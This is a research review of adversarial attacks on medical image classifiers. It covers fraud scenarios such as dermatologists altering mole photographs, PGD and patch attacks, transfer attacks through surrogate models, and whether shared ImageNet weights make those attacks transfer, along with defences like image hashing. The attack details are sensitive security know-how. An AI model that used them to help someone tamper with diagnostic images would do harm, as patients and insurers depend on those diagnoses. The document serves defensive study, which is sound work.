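Each of these views depends partly on whether anyone has a motive to attack. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, looked for likely attackers among the people who already handle medical images and earn money from the results. Their clearest example is dermatology in the United States, where doctors earn a fee for each procedure. One Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could respond to such fraud by requiring a deep-learning system to confirm from a photograph that a mole needs surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs to make the system agree. He would do best to pick borderline moles, because a human reviewer would struggle to prove him wrong.

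He could also submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. But retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier images and with its archive of past claims. An adversarial example would pass both checks because it is a new photograph of the right patient.

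The same paper describes a drug company that alters scans so that an algorithm reports a good trial result, and an insurer that alters mildly abnormal retinal photographs to avoid paying for eye surgery. In a March 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues add the example of a well-intentioned doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid and words the medical record to get past the insurer's risk algorithm.

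The article points to billing as evidence that the incentives exist. Some US providers already bill for more expensive services than they performed, and the article calls medical fraud a $250 billion industry. This shows that people will cheat payment systems for money, but not that they would choose adversarial images, which take more skill than typing a different billing code. The article does suggest that ordinary software could package such attacks fairly easily. The imaging scenarios also require an insurer or regulator to let an algorithm make or confirm the decision.

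To show that the attacks were feasible, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers in 2018. Each was a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays or melanoma in photographs of moles. They attacked with PGD and with adversarial patches. A patch is a computed picture that covers part of the image, and the same patch works on many images. For the transfer attacks, they trained a second model with the same architecture as the target. The table gives accuracy, with AUC in brackets.

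| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Mole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD computed on the target | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD computed on a surrogate | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch taken from a real image (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch computed on a surrogate | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

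The transfer attack on retinal photographs was almost as effective as the attack with full access. But the surrogate had the same architecture and starting weights as the target and, as Bortsova and colleagues note, the same training data. The experiment shows how damaging a transfer attack can be when the attacker matches all three. It included no randomly initialised networks for comparison, so it couldn't show how much the shared starting weights contributed.

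Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nearly all of the most successful published methods fine-tuned one of a small set of models pre-trained on ImageNet, and that this lack of variety could make it easier to build attacks that transfer.

### Avoid shared parts where security matters

Based on this suspicion, Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider before deployment whether users may have a motive to manipulate the system's output and whether they could manipulate its input without anyone noticing. If both hold, and especially if the system significantly affects clinical or financial decisions, they recommend taking precautions. Users would clearly have a motive to manipulate a model that decides insurance claims, but probably not a model that sorts a hospital's own archive.

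For systems that meet both conditions, they would start with explicit defences, which detect altered images, remove the perturbation or train the network to withstand it. They consider all of these only partly effective. Estimating a model's uncertainty, or which parts of an image influenced its output, can also help expose an attack, but an attacker who knows about these checks can evade them.

Since no defence is reliable, they also want to make it harder to build a good surrogate, partly by having developers disclose less. They advise developers not to publish the architecture, the source of the starting weights, the names of any public datasets used, or detailed information about the patients, scanners and protocols in the training data. They make an exception for the methods and data used to evaluate the system, because hiding those would make it harder to check that it is safe.

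The other way is to build the system with a custom architecture, random starting weights and less public data. They say this should only supplement explicit defences, and should not significantly reduce performance or substantially slow development.

The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require the developer to predict the attack. A defence against PGD may fail against a newer method, but every transfer attack needs a surrogate that resembles the target. Acting early also matters because hospitals are slow to replace software. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that most hospitals were still using a system of diagnostic codes from 1978 as late as 2013, although its successor had come out in 1990. A weakness in a deployed model could last for years, so it is easiest to avoid before training starts.

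Bortsova and colleagues' own conditions, though, give little support for random starting weights on the three datasets they tested. On retinal photographs, the loss of 0.08 in clean AUC is hard to call insignificant, and on lymph-node patches, random weights made matching models easier to attack. A developer could reasonably choose either random or pre-trained weights only on chest X-rays, where the loss was 0.03.

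Bortsova and colleagues don't say how large a loss counts as significant. They acknowledge that their advice may hurt performance and leave each developer to weigh that against how likely an attack is and what it could do. These results don't show the same difficulty with their advice on custom architectures, private data and disclosure, because the experiment tested no custom architectures and didn't measure how using less public data affects performance.

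### Keep the accurate weights and harden the model

The opposing view is that developers should keep pre-training because it improves accuracy on images nobody has tampered with, which presumably covers almost all patients. On clean retinal photographs, the pre-trained models ranked a diseased eye below a healthy one in 6% of pairs, compared with 14% for the randomly initialised models. A developer who gives up pre-training accepts these extra errors in everyday use to protect against an attack that may never happen.

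If the attacker always has a surrogate with the right architecture and starting weights, pre-training raises the AUC by 0.08 on untouched photographs and lowers it by 0.44 on altered ones. By a rough calculation, the two effects balance when about 15% of photographs are altered. This figure can't serve as a threshold, because the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores comparisons between an altered image and an untouched one. But it suggests that a screening programme with little fraud should prefer the pre-trained model. That model may be the worse choice for approving insurance claims, because a dishonest clinic could alter most of the images it sends.

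Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article supports this position on a related point, though it doesn't discuss replacing pre-trained weights. They argue that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are adequately resilient might do more harm than good, because the algorithms could improve care for millions of people and adequate resilience was not close. They also warn that acting too early could commit regulators to a wrong picture of the threat and to rules that are hard to change.

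They instead propose smaller steps, the most practical of which is to check the image itself. A camera or scanner can compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, when it takes the picture. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so an investigator can compare the stored hash with that of the image that reached the algorithm to see whether the image was altered in between. The check works the same way for pre-trained and randomly initialised models, so it doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy.

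Hashing has limits, however. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues describe an ophthalmologist who attaches an adversarial patch to the camera lens, so the image is already misleading when the camera computes the hash. A plain hash also changes when software legitimately resizes or compresses the file, so the hospital would have to keep the original or record every processing step. Someone would also have to install all this in hospitals, and Finlayson and colleagues stress that hospitals find it hard to update anything.

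Developers can also harden the model. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 article on radiology, follows Qayyum and colleagues in dividing defences into three groups. Developers can process the training or test images to make them harder to manipulate, make the model itself more resistant, or add other models that detect and neutralise adversarial examples.

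In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that general-purpose defences against adversarial attacks materially reduced accuracy, and that nobody had yet built models that were both highly accurate and robust. If a developer keeps ImageNet weights because their extra accuracy helps patients, but a defence then reduces accuracy by the same amount, the developer has gained nothing on unaltered images. Bortsova and colleagues recommend defences for both pre-trained and randomly initialised models, so the fair comparison is between the two with the same defences.

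More recent work hasn't produced a complete defence either. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, reviewed 78 studies and concluded that no single defence protects every layer of an autonomous AI system. This supports combining defences, but most medical classifiers are much simpler than those systems, so the finding doesn't show how well any combination would protect a diagnostic model.

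### Transfer attacks as an overstated danger

Most studies of transfer report an average, such as the share of adversarial examples that also mislead the target model. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this is the wrong measure for many real attackers, who get one attempt and need to know whether a particular image will work. They imagine a man who alters his appearance to evade an airport's face-recognition system and can't accept even a 20% chance of detection.

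Their explanation uses decision boundaries, which divide the space of possible images into regions, one for each answer a classifier can give. An adversarial example is an image that a small change has pushed across a boundary. It transfers if the same change also pushes the image across a boundary of the target model. Where that boundary lies depends on the training data, the learning method and, where the data are sparse, the random values training started from. An attacker may guess the data and the method but can't know the random values.

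They tested this in a setting that should favour the attacker. They trained a surrogate and 100 target models on the same MNIST images of handwritten digits. All the models had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. From 1,000 digits they computed 100,000 adversarial examples. On average, an example misled only 8% of the targets, and very few digits produced examples that misled 80% or more.

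With a larger network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the average rose to 36%. They then made matching examples on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. After excluding examples that misled no target, they found that the two surrogates led to the same outcome in only 27% of cases. Finally, they tried the MNIST examples on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have little in common with neural networks. The examples misled 74% of these targets, compared with 8% for neural networks, and success against one kind of target correlated only weakly with success against the other (0.24).

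Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is practically impossible to predict whether an attack will transfer to a specific target model without that model's weights, and that attackers who need to be sure of success will look for another method. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites their work to support the claim that researchers often overstate the practical implications of transfer, and calls for tests in realistic settings.

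The experiments are limited in what they show about medical models, partly because they used an attack called HopSkipJump, which leaves each example very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. An example that barely misleads the surrogate will easily fail on other models, whereas FGSM and PGD use the whole perturbation budget to raise the loss. In the MNIST experiments, success also depended much more on the original digit than on the particular perturbation. An attacker could train several models, keep the images that mislead most of them and so estimate his chances of success, at least if he knows roughly what kind of model the target is.

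The most important limit is that all the neural networks started from random weights. Katzir and Elovici blame much of the unpredictability on those random values, but two models that start from the same ImageNet weights differ at the start only in any newly added layers. In the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, where both models were pre-trained, the transfer attack reduced accuracy on retinal photographs to 0.01%. An attacker who knew that his surrogate matched the target that well could be almost certain of success on any given retinal photograph, but not on a photograph of a mole, because the target model still classified 37.9% of the altered mole photographs correctly.

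Medical fraud also differs from the airport case. When an attack on a diagnostic model fails, the model usually gives the correct diagnosis, which looks like an ordinary result. A clinic that submits hundreds of claims can tolerate some refusals, and a company that wants to bias a drug trial needs to shift the average over many scans. The argument from unpredictability applies better to someone who needs a wrong diagnosis for one particular patient.

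### Attacks on commercial vision services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited*, the 2022 study of vision platforms, tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The researchers sent altered images to these services without knowing how the systems were designed. Google misclassified everyday objects in 23.2% of cases, Baidu in 19.3%, Amazon in 7.1% and Alibaba in 6.4%, averaged over the ResNet surrogates. Error rates for classifying faces as male or female ranged from 2.8% to 11.7% on the three services that offered this task.

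The researchers conclude that transfer attacks perform poorly on average but should still be taken seriously, because they require few resources and a well-chosen method does better than the average. FGSM, the simplest gradient method, was among the best. The low averages support the view that laboratory studies exaggerate the danger, though one success in five might be enough for a fraudster.

Even these rates may overstate the attacks' effect, because they count every wrong answer, including any that the service would have given for the original image. Another test suggests that noise alone caused some of the errors. The researchers randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.1, and repeated this until the result misled the surrogate or for up to 1,000 attempts. Although this method doesn't use the surrogate's gradient, it produced error rates of 39.1% at Google and 16.5% at Amazon,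 higher than those of many gradient attacks with the same pixel limit. The researchers attribute this to the total size of the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that the services struggle with very noisy images, which would make the test a poor guide to subtle attacks.

Pre-training the surrogate changed the rates by only 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points, helping the attacks on faces but having mixed effects on objects. The face surrogates are closer to medical practice because the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, whereas for objects they retrained only the last layer. Nobody outside the companies knows what weights the services started from, so these figures can't show what happens when the surrogate and the service start from the same weights.

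### Whether medical models are easy to attack

Bortsova and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues (2021) found medical models easier to attack than models for everyday photographs. In white-box attacks, much smaller perturbations did nearly the maximum damage. This seems to contradict Bortsova and colleagues' remark that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the weights.

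The two findings are compatible because a white-box test measures how sensitive one model is to the worst possible change, while a transfer test also depends on whether a second model reacts to the same change. A medical model could be extremely sensitive and still be hard to attack without access to it. But the remark by Bortsova and colleagues doesn't apply to their own pre-trained retinal models, which failed completely under almost invisible changes.

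They also caution against ranking medical fields by how easy they are to attack. A perturbation of the same maximum size may do more damage to one kind of image but also be easier to see in it.

### Getting the altered image into the system

An adversarial example can do harm only if it reaches the model. Bortsova and colleagues assume that the attacker can feed images directly into the network, which is most realistic for insiders, such as a clinic that photographs its own patients and sends the files to an insurer. Outsiders would need to break in. A 2020 investigation by the security firm CybelAngel, which Bortsova and colleagues cite, found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could view those images without hacking tools, but not necessarily replace them with altered versions and have a hospital's model analyse them.

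Software between the camera and the network is another obstacle for attackers. Bortsova and colleagues cropped each retinal photograph to the visible part of the eye and rescaled it to 512 by 512 pixels, and they rescaled X-rays to 256 by 256. An attacker who can change only the original file needs a pattern that survives these steps, and another developer may use different ones. However, hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposure. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that this makes medicine easier to attack than self-driving cars, where a misleading road sign has to work from many angles and in changing light.

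A doctor who looks at the image may catch the error, since the signs of disease are still there. This protects patients less when the case is borderline or the doctor tends to trust the software, and it doesn't protect them if no doctor checks the image. In April 2018 the FDA announced its approval of the first algorithm to diagnose from images without a clinician's input, for diabetic eye disease. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, a 2021 study of a single diagnostic model, left the effect of manipulated images on doctors' own judgement to later research.

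### The record of real attacks

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet been found in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of them worked, said in its announcement of the article that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact in the real world. Both statements come from the same group, so they count as one piece of evidence.

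They are also more than seven years old, so they aren't evidence of whether anyone has attacked a clinical system since. Later papers mostly discuss what could happen. In 2021, Bortsova and colleagues described adversarial attacks on insurance and clinical decisions as a future possibility, and in February 2026 Radanliev and colleagues wrote that small changes to X-ray images could make a diagnostic system miss cancers. Neither statement is evidence that an attack has or hasn't happened.

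A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety. An altered image can look normal, and a wrong result looks like an ordinary software mistake. Unless a hospital or insurer keeps the original images or their hashes, it may have no way to tell that an image was altered. Developers therefore can't estimate the risk by counting known attacks, and have to rely on experiments and on what they know about attackers' motives and access.

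### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments could establish, such as why attacks transfer. If they transfer because pre-trained models all keep similar features learned from ImageNet, using different starting weights would remove a weakness. But if models become alike mainly by learning the same task, a developer who gives up ImageNet weights would lose accuracy and gain little protection.

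Training images could matter as much as weights. A hospital with a large private archive could keep using the public weights if attacks fail whenever the surrogate has learned from other patients. The risk also depends on how much an attacker has to know about the target, since the most alarming results come from surrogates that match it closely. If a rough guess works almost as well, keeping the design secret achieves little. If attackers need an exact match, the ordinary differences between developers' models already provide some protection.

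Both sides also rely on experiments with older convolutional networks. Foundation models could worsen the problem if most hospitals adopt the same few, or reduce it if developers choose among many and adapt them heavily.

Even if everyone agreed on the danger, developers would still need to know the drawbacks of the alternatives. Training from random weights may work well enough with 100,000 labelled images but badly with 4,000, and a custom architecture takes time to design and test. The case for keeping ImageNet weights also depends heavily on defences that can stop attacks crafted on similar pre-trained models, even when the attacker knows which defence is in place, without losing the accuracy gained from pre-training.

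## Why shared starting weights could make attacks transfer

ImageNet pre-training could help attacks transfer by making two models more alike, either because they started from the same weights or because both still use features learned from ImageNet. It could also make models better surrogates or weaker targets, whether or not they resemble each other.

### How far the target's loss rises

When the changes to an image are small, a model's loss changes by roughly the change in each pixel times the gradient at that pixel, added up over all the pixels. Let g be the target's gradient for some image and ĝ the surrogate's. FGSM computed on the surrogate changes the image by ε · sign(ĝ), so the target's loss rises by about

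$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \epsilon \; g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat g) = \epsilon \sum_i g_i \, \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)$$

Changing a pixel raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if the signs differ, in proportion to the size of the target's gradient at that pixel. The total rise is greatest when the signs match everywhere, as they do in a white-box attack. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate whose signs agree with the target's, especially where the target's gradient is large. The same degree of agreement also raises the loss more when the target's gradient is larger overall.

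Take an image with only three pixels and a target whose gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1):

| Attack computed on | Gradient | Signs | Rise in the target's loss, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | (+, −, +) | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Surrogate A | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (+, −, −) | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Surrogate B | (−0.1, −0.3, 0.4) | (−, −, +) | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.2 |

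Both surrogates have the correct sign for two of the three pixels. But surrogate B has the wrong sign for the pixel that most affects the target's loss, so its attack lowers that loss and strengthens the target's correct prediction.

With a real image, much weaker agreement can be enough, so a surrogate can succeed even if it only roughly resembles its target. If the target's gradient were equally large at all 786,432 values of a retinal photograph, a surrogate with 51% of the signs right would achieve 2% of the maximum rise. A random pattern of signs would typically achieve about 0.1%, up or down, because its correct and incorrect signs nearly cancel out. This is why shuffled noise did so little damage in the 2021 experiment.

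Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general version of this result, in which the right measure of agreement between the two gradients depends on how the attack limits the change to the image. If the attack limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the example, the cosine is 0.90 for surrogate A and 0.18 for surrogate B, so an attack of this kind computed on surrogate B would raise the target's loss slightly, although FGSM on the same surrogate lowers it.

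They tested the theory on handwritten eights and nines and on Android apps, including malware. The more closely the gradients matched, the closer a transfer attack came to being as damaging as a white-box attack. Simpler surrogates, trained with a stronger penalty on complexity, tended to work better because their loss depended less on the particular training examples used. Among targets of the same type, the simpler ones had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. None of these models was pre-trained or medical, so the experiments support the theory but don't show how ImageNet weights affect transfer.

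The formula is also an approximation for small changes. PGD computes all its steps on the surrogate, so how well the later steps work on the target model depends on how similar the two models still are at some distance from the original image.

### Models for the same task are already close

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models lie in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They started from images of handwritten digits and moved each one in the direction of an adversarial example until the model's classification changed. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average straight-line distance to a neural network's boundary was 1.64. In the same direction, a second neural network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first. Their attacks moved each image by up to 5, which is far enough to go well past both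 boundaries.

Katzir and Elovici's attack on digits stopped just past the surrogate's boundary, so even a small gap between that boundary and the target's may help explain the low success rates they reported.

Tramèr and colleagues found that decision boundaries were similarly close between neural networks and much simpler models such as logistic regression, which can't share weights with a neural network. *TRS* (2021) explains this theoretically by arguing that two classifiers with few errors must have close boundaries wherever ordinary images are common. But Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a version of the digit task on which attacks failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

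So attacks can transfer between models that have nothing in common except their task, and the question is what ImageNet weights add. Bortsova and colleagues believe that pre-training brings decision boundaries closer together, either because both models start from the same weights or because both keep features from ImageNet. They add that pre-trained models need less training, which may strengthen the effect of a common start. Two other explanations don't require the models to be alike at all:

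| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Common starting point: fine-tuning leaves both models near the weights they started from | Pre-training helps the attacker only if both models start from the same weights, and so have the same architecture |
| Retained features: both models still use what they learned from ImageNet | Pre-training also helps between different architectures |
| Better surrogates: pre-trained models give the attacker more useful gradients | Pre-trained surrogates do better against every target |
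| Fragile targets: pre-trained models are more sensitive to any attack | Pre-trained targets do worse against every surrogate |

In terms of the formula, fragile targets would have larger gradients, while the other three explanations concern how well the gradients agree.

### Fine-tuned networks stay in the same region

The best evidence for a common starting point comes from Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. They fine-tuned the same ImageNet weights twice on the same task, then blended the two finished networks by averaging their weights in different proportions:

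$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde{\Theta}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here Θ and Θ̃ are the weights of the two networks, and λ is the share of the second. Blending two good networks normally gives a bad one, because each network's weights work only in combination. But the blends of two fine-tuned networks worked about as well as the originals, and some slightly better. If each set of weights is a place on a map and its loss is the altitude, the two networks lie in the same basin, with no ridge between them. This was true for chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset as well as for photographs and simple drawings.

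Neyshabur and colleagues found clear ridges of higher loss between networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random values. A shared starting point therefore isn't enough to keep two networks in the same low-loss region, but starting from ImageNet weights seems to keep them there.

*Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) took the weight changes from one pre-trained network's training, applied them to a second network with different pre-trained weights, and fine-tuned the result. The resulting network ended up in nearly the same basin as one fine-tuned from the second set of weights in the ordinary way. This suggests that the starting weights largely determine which basin a network ends up in.

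These basins describe how the loss changes with a network's weights, but an attack depends on how it changes with the pixels. Two networks in the same basin probably respond similarly to pixels, but Neyshabur and colleagues didn't attack their networks or compare their gradients with respect to the image.

On chest X-rays, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 200 apart, and those of a fine-tuned network were 237 from the ImageNet weights. If the two had moved away from the ImageNet weights in unrelated directions, they would have ended up about 336 apart. They must have moved partly in the same direction, so some of their similarity comes from training on the same X-rays from the same starting weights. Two networks trained from random weights were 255 apart on this task, not much further than the fine-tuned pair. On the three non-medical datasets, the random pair was about four times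 as far apart as the fine-tuned pair.

### Which features the networks keep

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) studied how much networks change during training on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It compared two large standard networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, with much smaller custom ones. The large networks changed much less, particularly in the layers nearest the image. In the first layer of ResNet-50, the similarity of two networks before training strongly predicted their similarity afterwards.

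The large networks also changed little when they started from random weights, so the small change in pre-trained networks does not prove that ImageNet features are useful in medicine. Raghu and colleagues conclude that the networks have more weights than the task needs, so many can stay near their starting values without doing any harm. Pre-trained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting weights than randomly initialized ones only in the lowest two stages, which is where Raghu and colleagues locate the meaningful reuse of ImageNet features.

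Both studies compared pairs of trained ResNet-50 networks stage by stage. They used different similarity measures, CKA and CCA, so their results can be compared only within each study. On both measures, a higher score means the two networks are more alike at that stage.

| Stage, from image to output | Two pre-trained (Neyshabur, CKA) | Pre-trained and original ImageNet network (Neyshabur, CKA) | Two random (Neyshabur, CKA) | Two pre-trained (Raghu, CCA) | Two random (Raghu, CCA) |
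|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Stage 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Stage 2 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Stage 3 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Stage 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In both studies, pre-trained pairs are more alike than random pairs, but the gap is much smaller near the output. The studies differ on how similar random pairs are. The scores from Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that random networks have almost nothing in common, while in Raghu and colleagues' results, random pairs score not far below pre-trained ones. Attacks do transfer between random networks, so a score near zero can't mean that two networks share no weaknesses.

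At every stage, the fine-tuned networks resemble each other more than they resemble the original ImageNet network, so features retained from ImageNet account for only part of their similarity. The rest developed during fine-tuning on the same medical images. Networks fine-tuned at two hospitals with different patients might have less of this added similarity.

Raghu and colleagues also found that in the upper layers of large networks, two models that started from random weights resembled each other more than either resembled a pre-trained model. In their small networks the starting weights made less difference, and one lost some of the edge detectors that came with the ImageNet weights. If attacks follow this pattern, pre-training should matter less for transfer between small networks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

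### Splitting up the 2021 results

The attack results published by Bortsova and colleagues can be used to test the predictions because they include pairs in which only one model is pre-trained. The table below is calculated from their published averages, and they don't report these figures themselves. The attacker's gain from matching is the target's AUC under attack from a mismatched surrogate minus its AUC under attack from a matched one. The matching effect is the mean of the gains for targets with and without pre-training, or equivalently the mean AUC of mixed pairs minus the mean AUC of like pairs.

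| Architectures | Images | Gain against pre-trained targets | Gain against random targets | Matching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Retinal photographs | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Same | Chest X-rays | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Same | Lymph-node patches | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Different | Retinal photographs | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Different | Chest X-rays | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Different | Lymph-node patches | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

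For retinal photographs with different architectures, for example, the mixed pairs average 0.785 and the like pairs 0.395, which gives 0.39.

Shared starting weights can't explain the gains against random targets, because the random networks in this experiment all started from different values. With the same architecture, an attacker facing a random target still gained between 0.15 and 0.19 by using a random surrogate. This fits better with the finding by Raghu and colleagues that random networks resemble each other more than they resemble pre-trained ones. Networks that learn a task from scratch may tend to solve it in similar ways.

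Better surrogates can't be the main reason that attacks transfer between pre-trained models. In all three datasets, pre-trained surrogates do worse than randomly initialized ones against randomly initialized targets of the same architecture. On retinal photographs, where pre-training improved accuracy most, the individual results from Bortsova and colleagues show the randomly initialized surrogate doing more damage to these targets in seven of eight comparisons. Better gradients could still contribute if a mismatch in starting weights hurts the attack more than a better surrogate helps it.

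**Fragile targets.** Pre-trained models may be easier to attack, whatever the surrogate's starting weights. The retinal results also count against this explanation, because pre-trained targets held up well against randomly initialized surrogates. The chest X-ray results fit it better. When the two models had the same architecture but different starting weights, pre-trained targets lost 0.23 of their clean AUC and random targets lost only 0.12. Pre-trained X-ray models may be more sensitive, or the random X-ray surrogates may have been better at attacking.

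**Common starting point.** On X-rays and lymph-node patches, the gain from matching almost disappears when the architectures differ, both for pre-trained pairs and for random pairs. Shared starting weights would predict this for the pre-trained pairs, but the random pairs never had shared weights, so they can serve as a control for the effect of architecture. On X-rays, sharing an architecture increased the gain from matching by 0.15 for pre-trained targets and 0.14 for random ones, which leaves a difference of only 0.01 to attribute to shared starting weights. On lymph-node patches, the difference is negative (0.10 for pre-trained targets and 0.21 for random ones).

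Only the retinal photographs show a substantial difference. The increase was 0.18 for pre-trained targets and 0.03 for randomly initialized ones, a difference of 0.15. The true difference could be larger, because the pre-trained pairs with the same architecture had already reached an AUC of 0.00, the lowest possible value. It could also be smaller, because each average comes from only two targets.

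The retinal data give the strongest support to the idea that attacks transfer because networks retain features from ImageNet. An attacker facing a pre-trained target gained 0.62 from using a pre-trained surrogate even when the architectures differed, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on starting from the same weights. Bortsova and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their results. On X-rays the corresponding gain was only 0.09, and on lymph-node patches it was zero. These results are compatible with that idea if the networks kept less from ImageNet on those tasks, but nobody measured how much they kept.

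It is also a little surprising that features in the lowest layers could have such a large effect, since different architectures process them differently in higher layers. My guess is that this happens because adversarial changes are fine patterns of light and dark, which the lowest layers are the first to process.

### Accuracy as a rival explanation

The retinal results also fit the explanation that attacks transfer better when both models are accurate. Two accurate models may agree because both have learned the signs of disease that matter, and the theory in *TRS* is consistent with this. Unlike the better-surrogate explanation, this one correctly predicts that a pre-trained surrogate will have no special advantage against a less accurate, randomly initialized target. It also predicts that pre-training will help attackers most on the tasks where it improves accuracy most, and the three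 datasets follow that order.

The 2021 experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of retained features, because all of the more accurate retinal models were pre-trained. Raghu and colleagues give a reason to favour retained features. With many more retinal photographs, their randomly initialised networks were almost as accurate as the pre-trained ones, but the large networks still differed in their upper-layer features depending on how they were initialised. They didn't attack these networks, though, so the differences might not have mattered to an attacker.

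If attacks transfer because models retain features from pre-training, an equally accurate model trained from random weights would be safer. If they transfer because the models are accurate, developers could get that protection only by building a less accurate model. Either way, changing the architecture alone looks like weak protection for a retinal model that still starts from ImageNet weights. In their 2026 review, Radanliev and colleagues name architectural similarity as one of the critical influences on transfer, but shared pre-training mattered more on retinal photographs.

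### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train one architecture on ImageNet twice, from different random values, to produce two sets of weights that should contain similar features but aren't copies. Researchers would then fine-tune networks from both sets on the same medical images. Retained features would be the better explanation if attacks transferred as well between the two sets as within one, and the common starting point would be the better explanation if they transferred much less well. Raghu and colleagues considered repeating the ImageNet training for each run, but used one fixed set of weights because developers normally do. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiment with small photographs, attacks transferred more successfully between networks with a shared origin, but those networks shared both weights and features, so the result can't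 separate the two explanations.

A second experiment would test shared starting weights without ImageNet by training two networks from the same random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that such networks end up in different basins of the loss landscape. But if large networks hardly change in their lowest layers during training, as Raghu and colleagues found, those layers would still be nearly identical. Testing adversarial examples made for one network on the other would show whether that similarity is enough for attacks to transfer.

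Pre-training also gives a network's weights a suitable scale, regardless of the features they encode. Raghu and colleagues tested the effect of scale alone by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights in each layer, which destroys the features but keeps the scale. Networks that started with these weights still learned faster than networks that started with ordinary random weights. If attacks also transferred unusually well between them, neither retained features nor shared starting weights could be the whole explanation.

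To test the effect of accuracy, researchers would need random and pre-trained networks that perform equally well on clean images. For retinal photographs, that probably means a dataset closer in size to the 250,000 training images that Raghu and colleagues used than to the 39,000 in the 2021 experiment. All of these tests should use several training runs for each condition and include perturbation budgets below 0.02, so that the AUC doesn't fall to zero.

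Researchers can test these explanations without training new networks, because the models from the 2021 experiment are public. For any pair of networks, they can compute how large the target's gradient is and how well the signs of the surrogate's gradient agree with it. If pre-trained X-ray models are fragile, their gradients should be larger relative to the change in loss needed to alter an answer. The gradients of pre-trained retinal models should agree unusually well if the models share features, even between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

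## How much depends on shared training data

An attacker can download the same ImageNet weights that a hospital uses, but not the hospital's private scans. The protection this gives the hospital depends on how well attacks transfer between models trained on different patients' scans.

### An early test on handwritten digits

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B had different architectures and learned from the first half. Network C had the same architecture as A but learned from the second half. For each network, they looked for the smallest change to each test digit that would make the network misclassify it, then tried the altered digits on the other two networks. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged by roughly two thirds.

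| Surrogate → target | What the two networks share | Target's errors, smallest changes | Target's errors, enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Images | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | Images | 6.3% | 96% |
| A → C | Architecture | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | Architecture | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | Neither | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | Neither | 8.2% | 50% |

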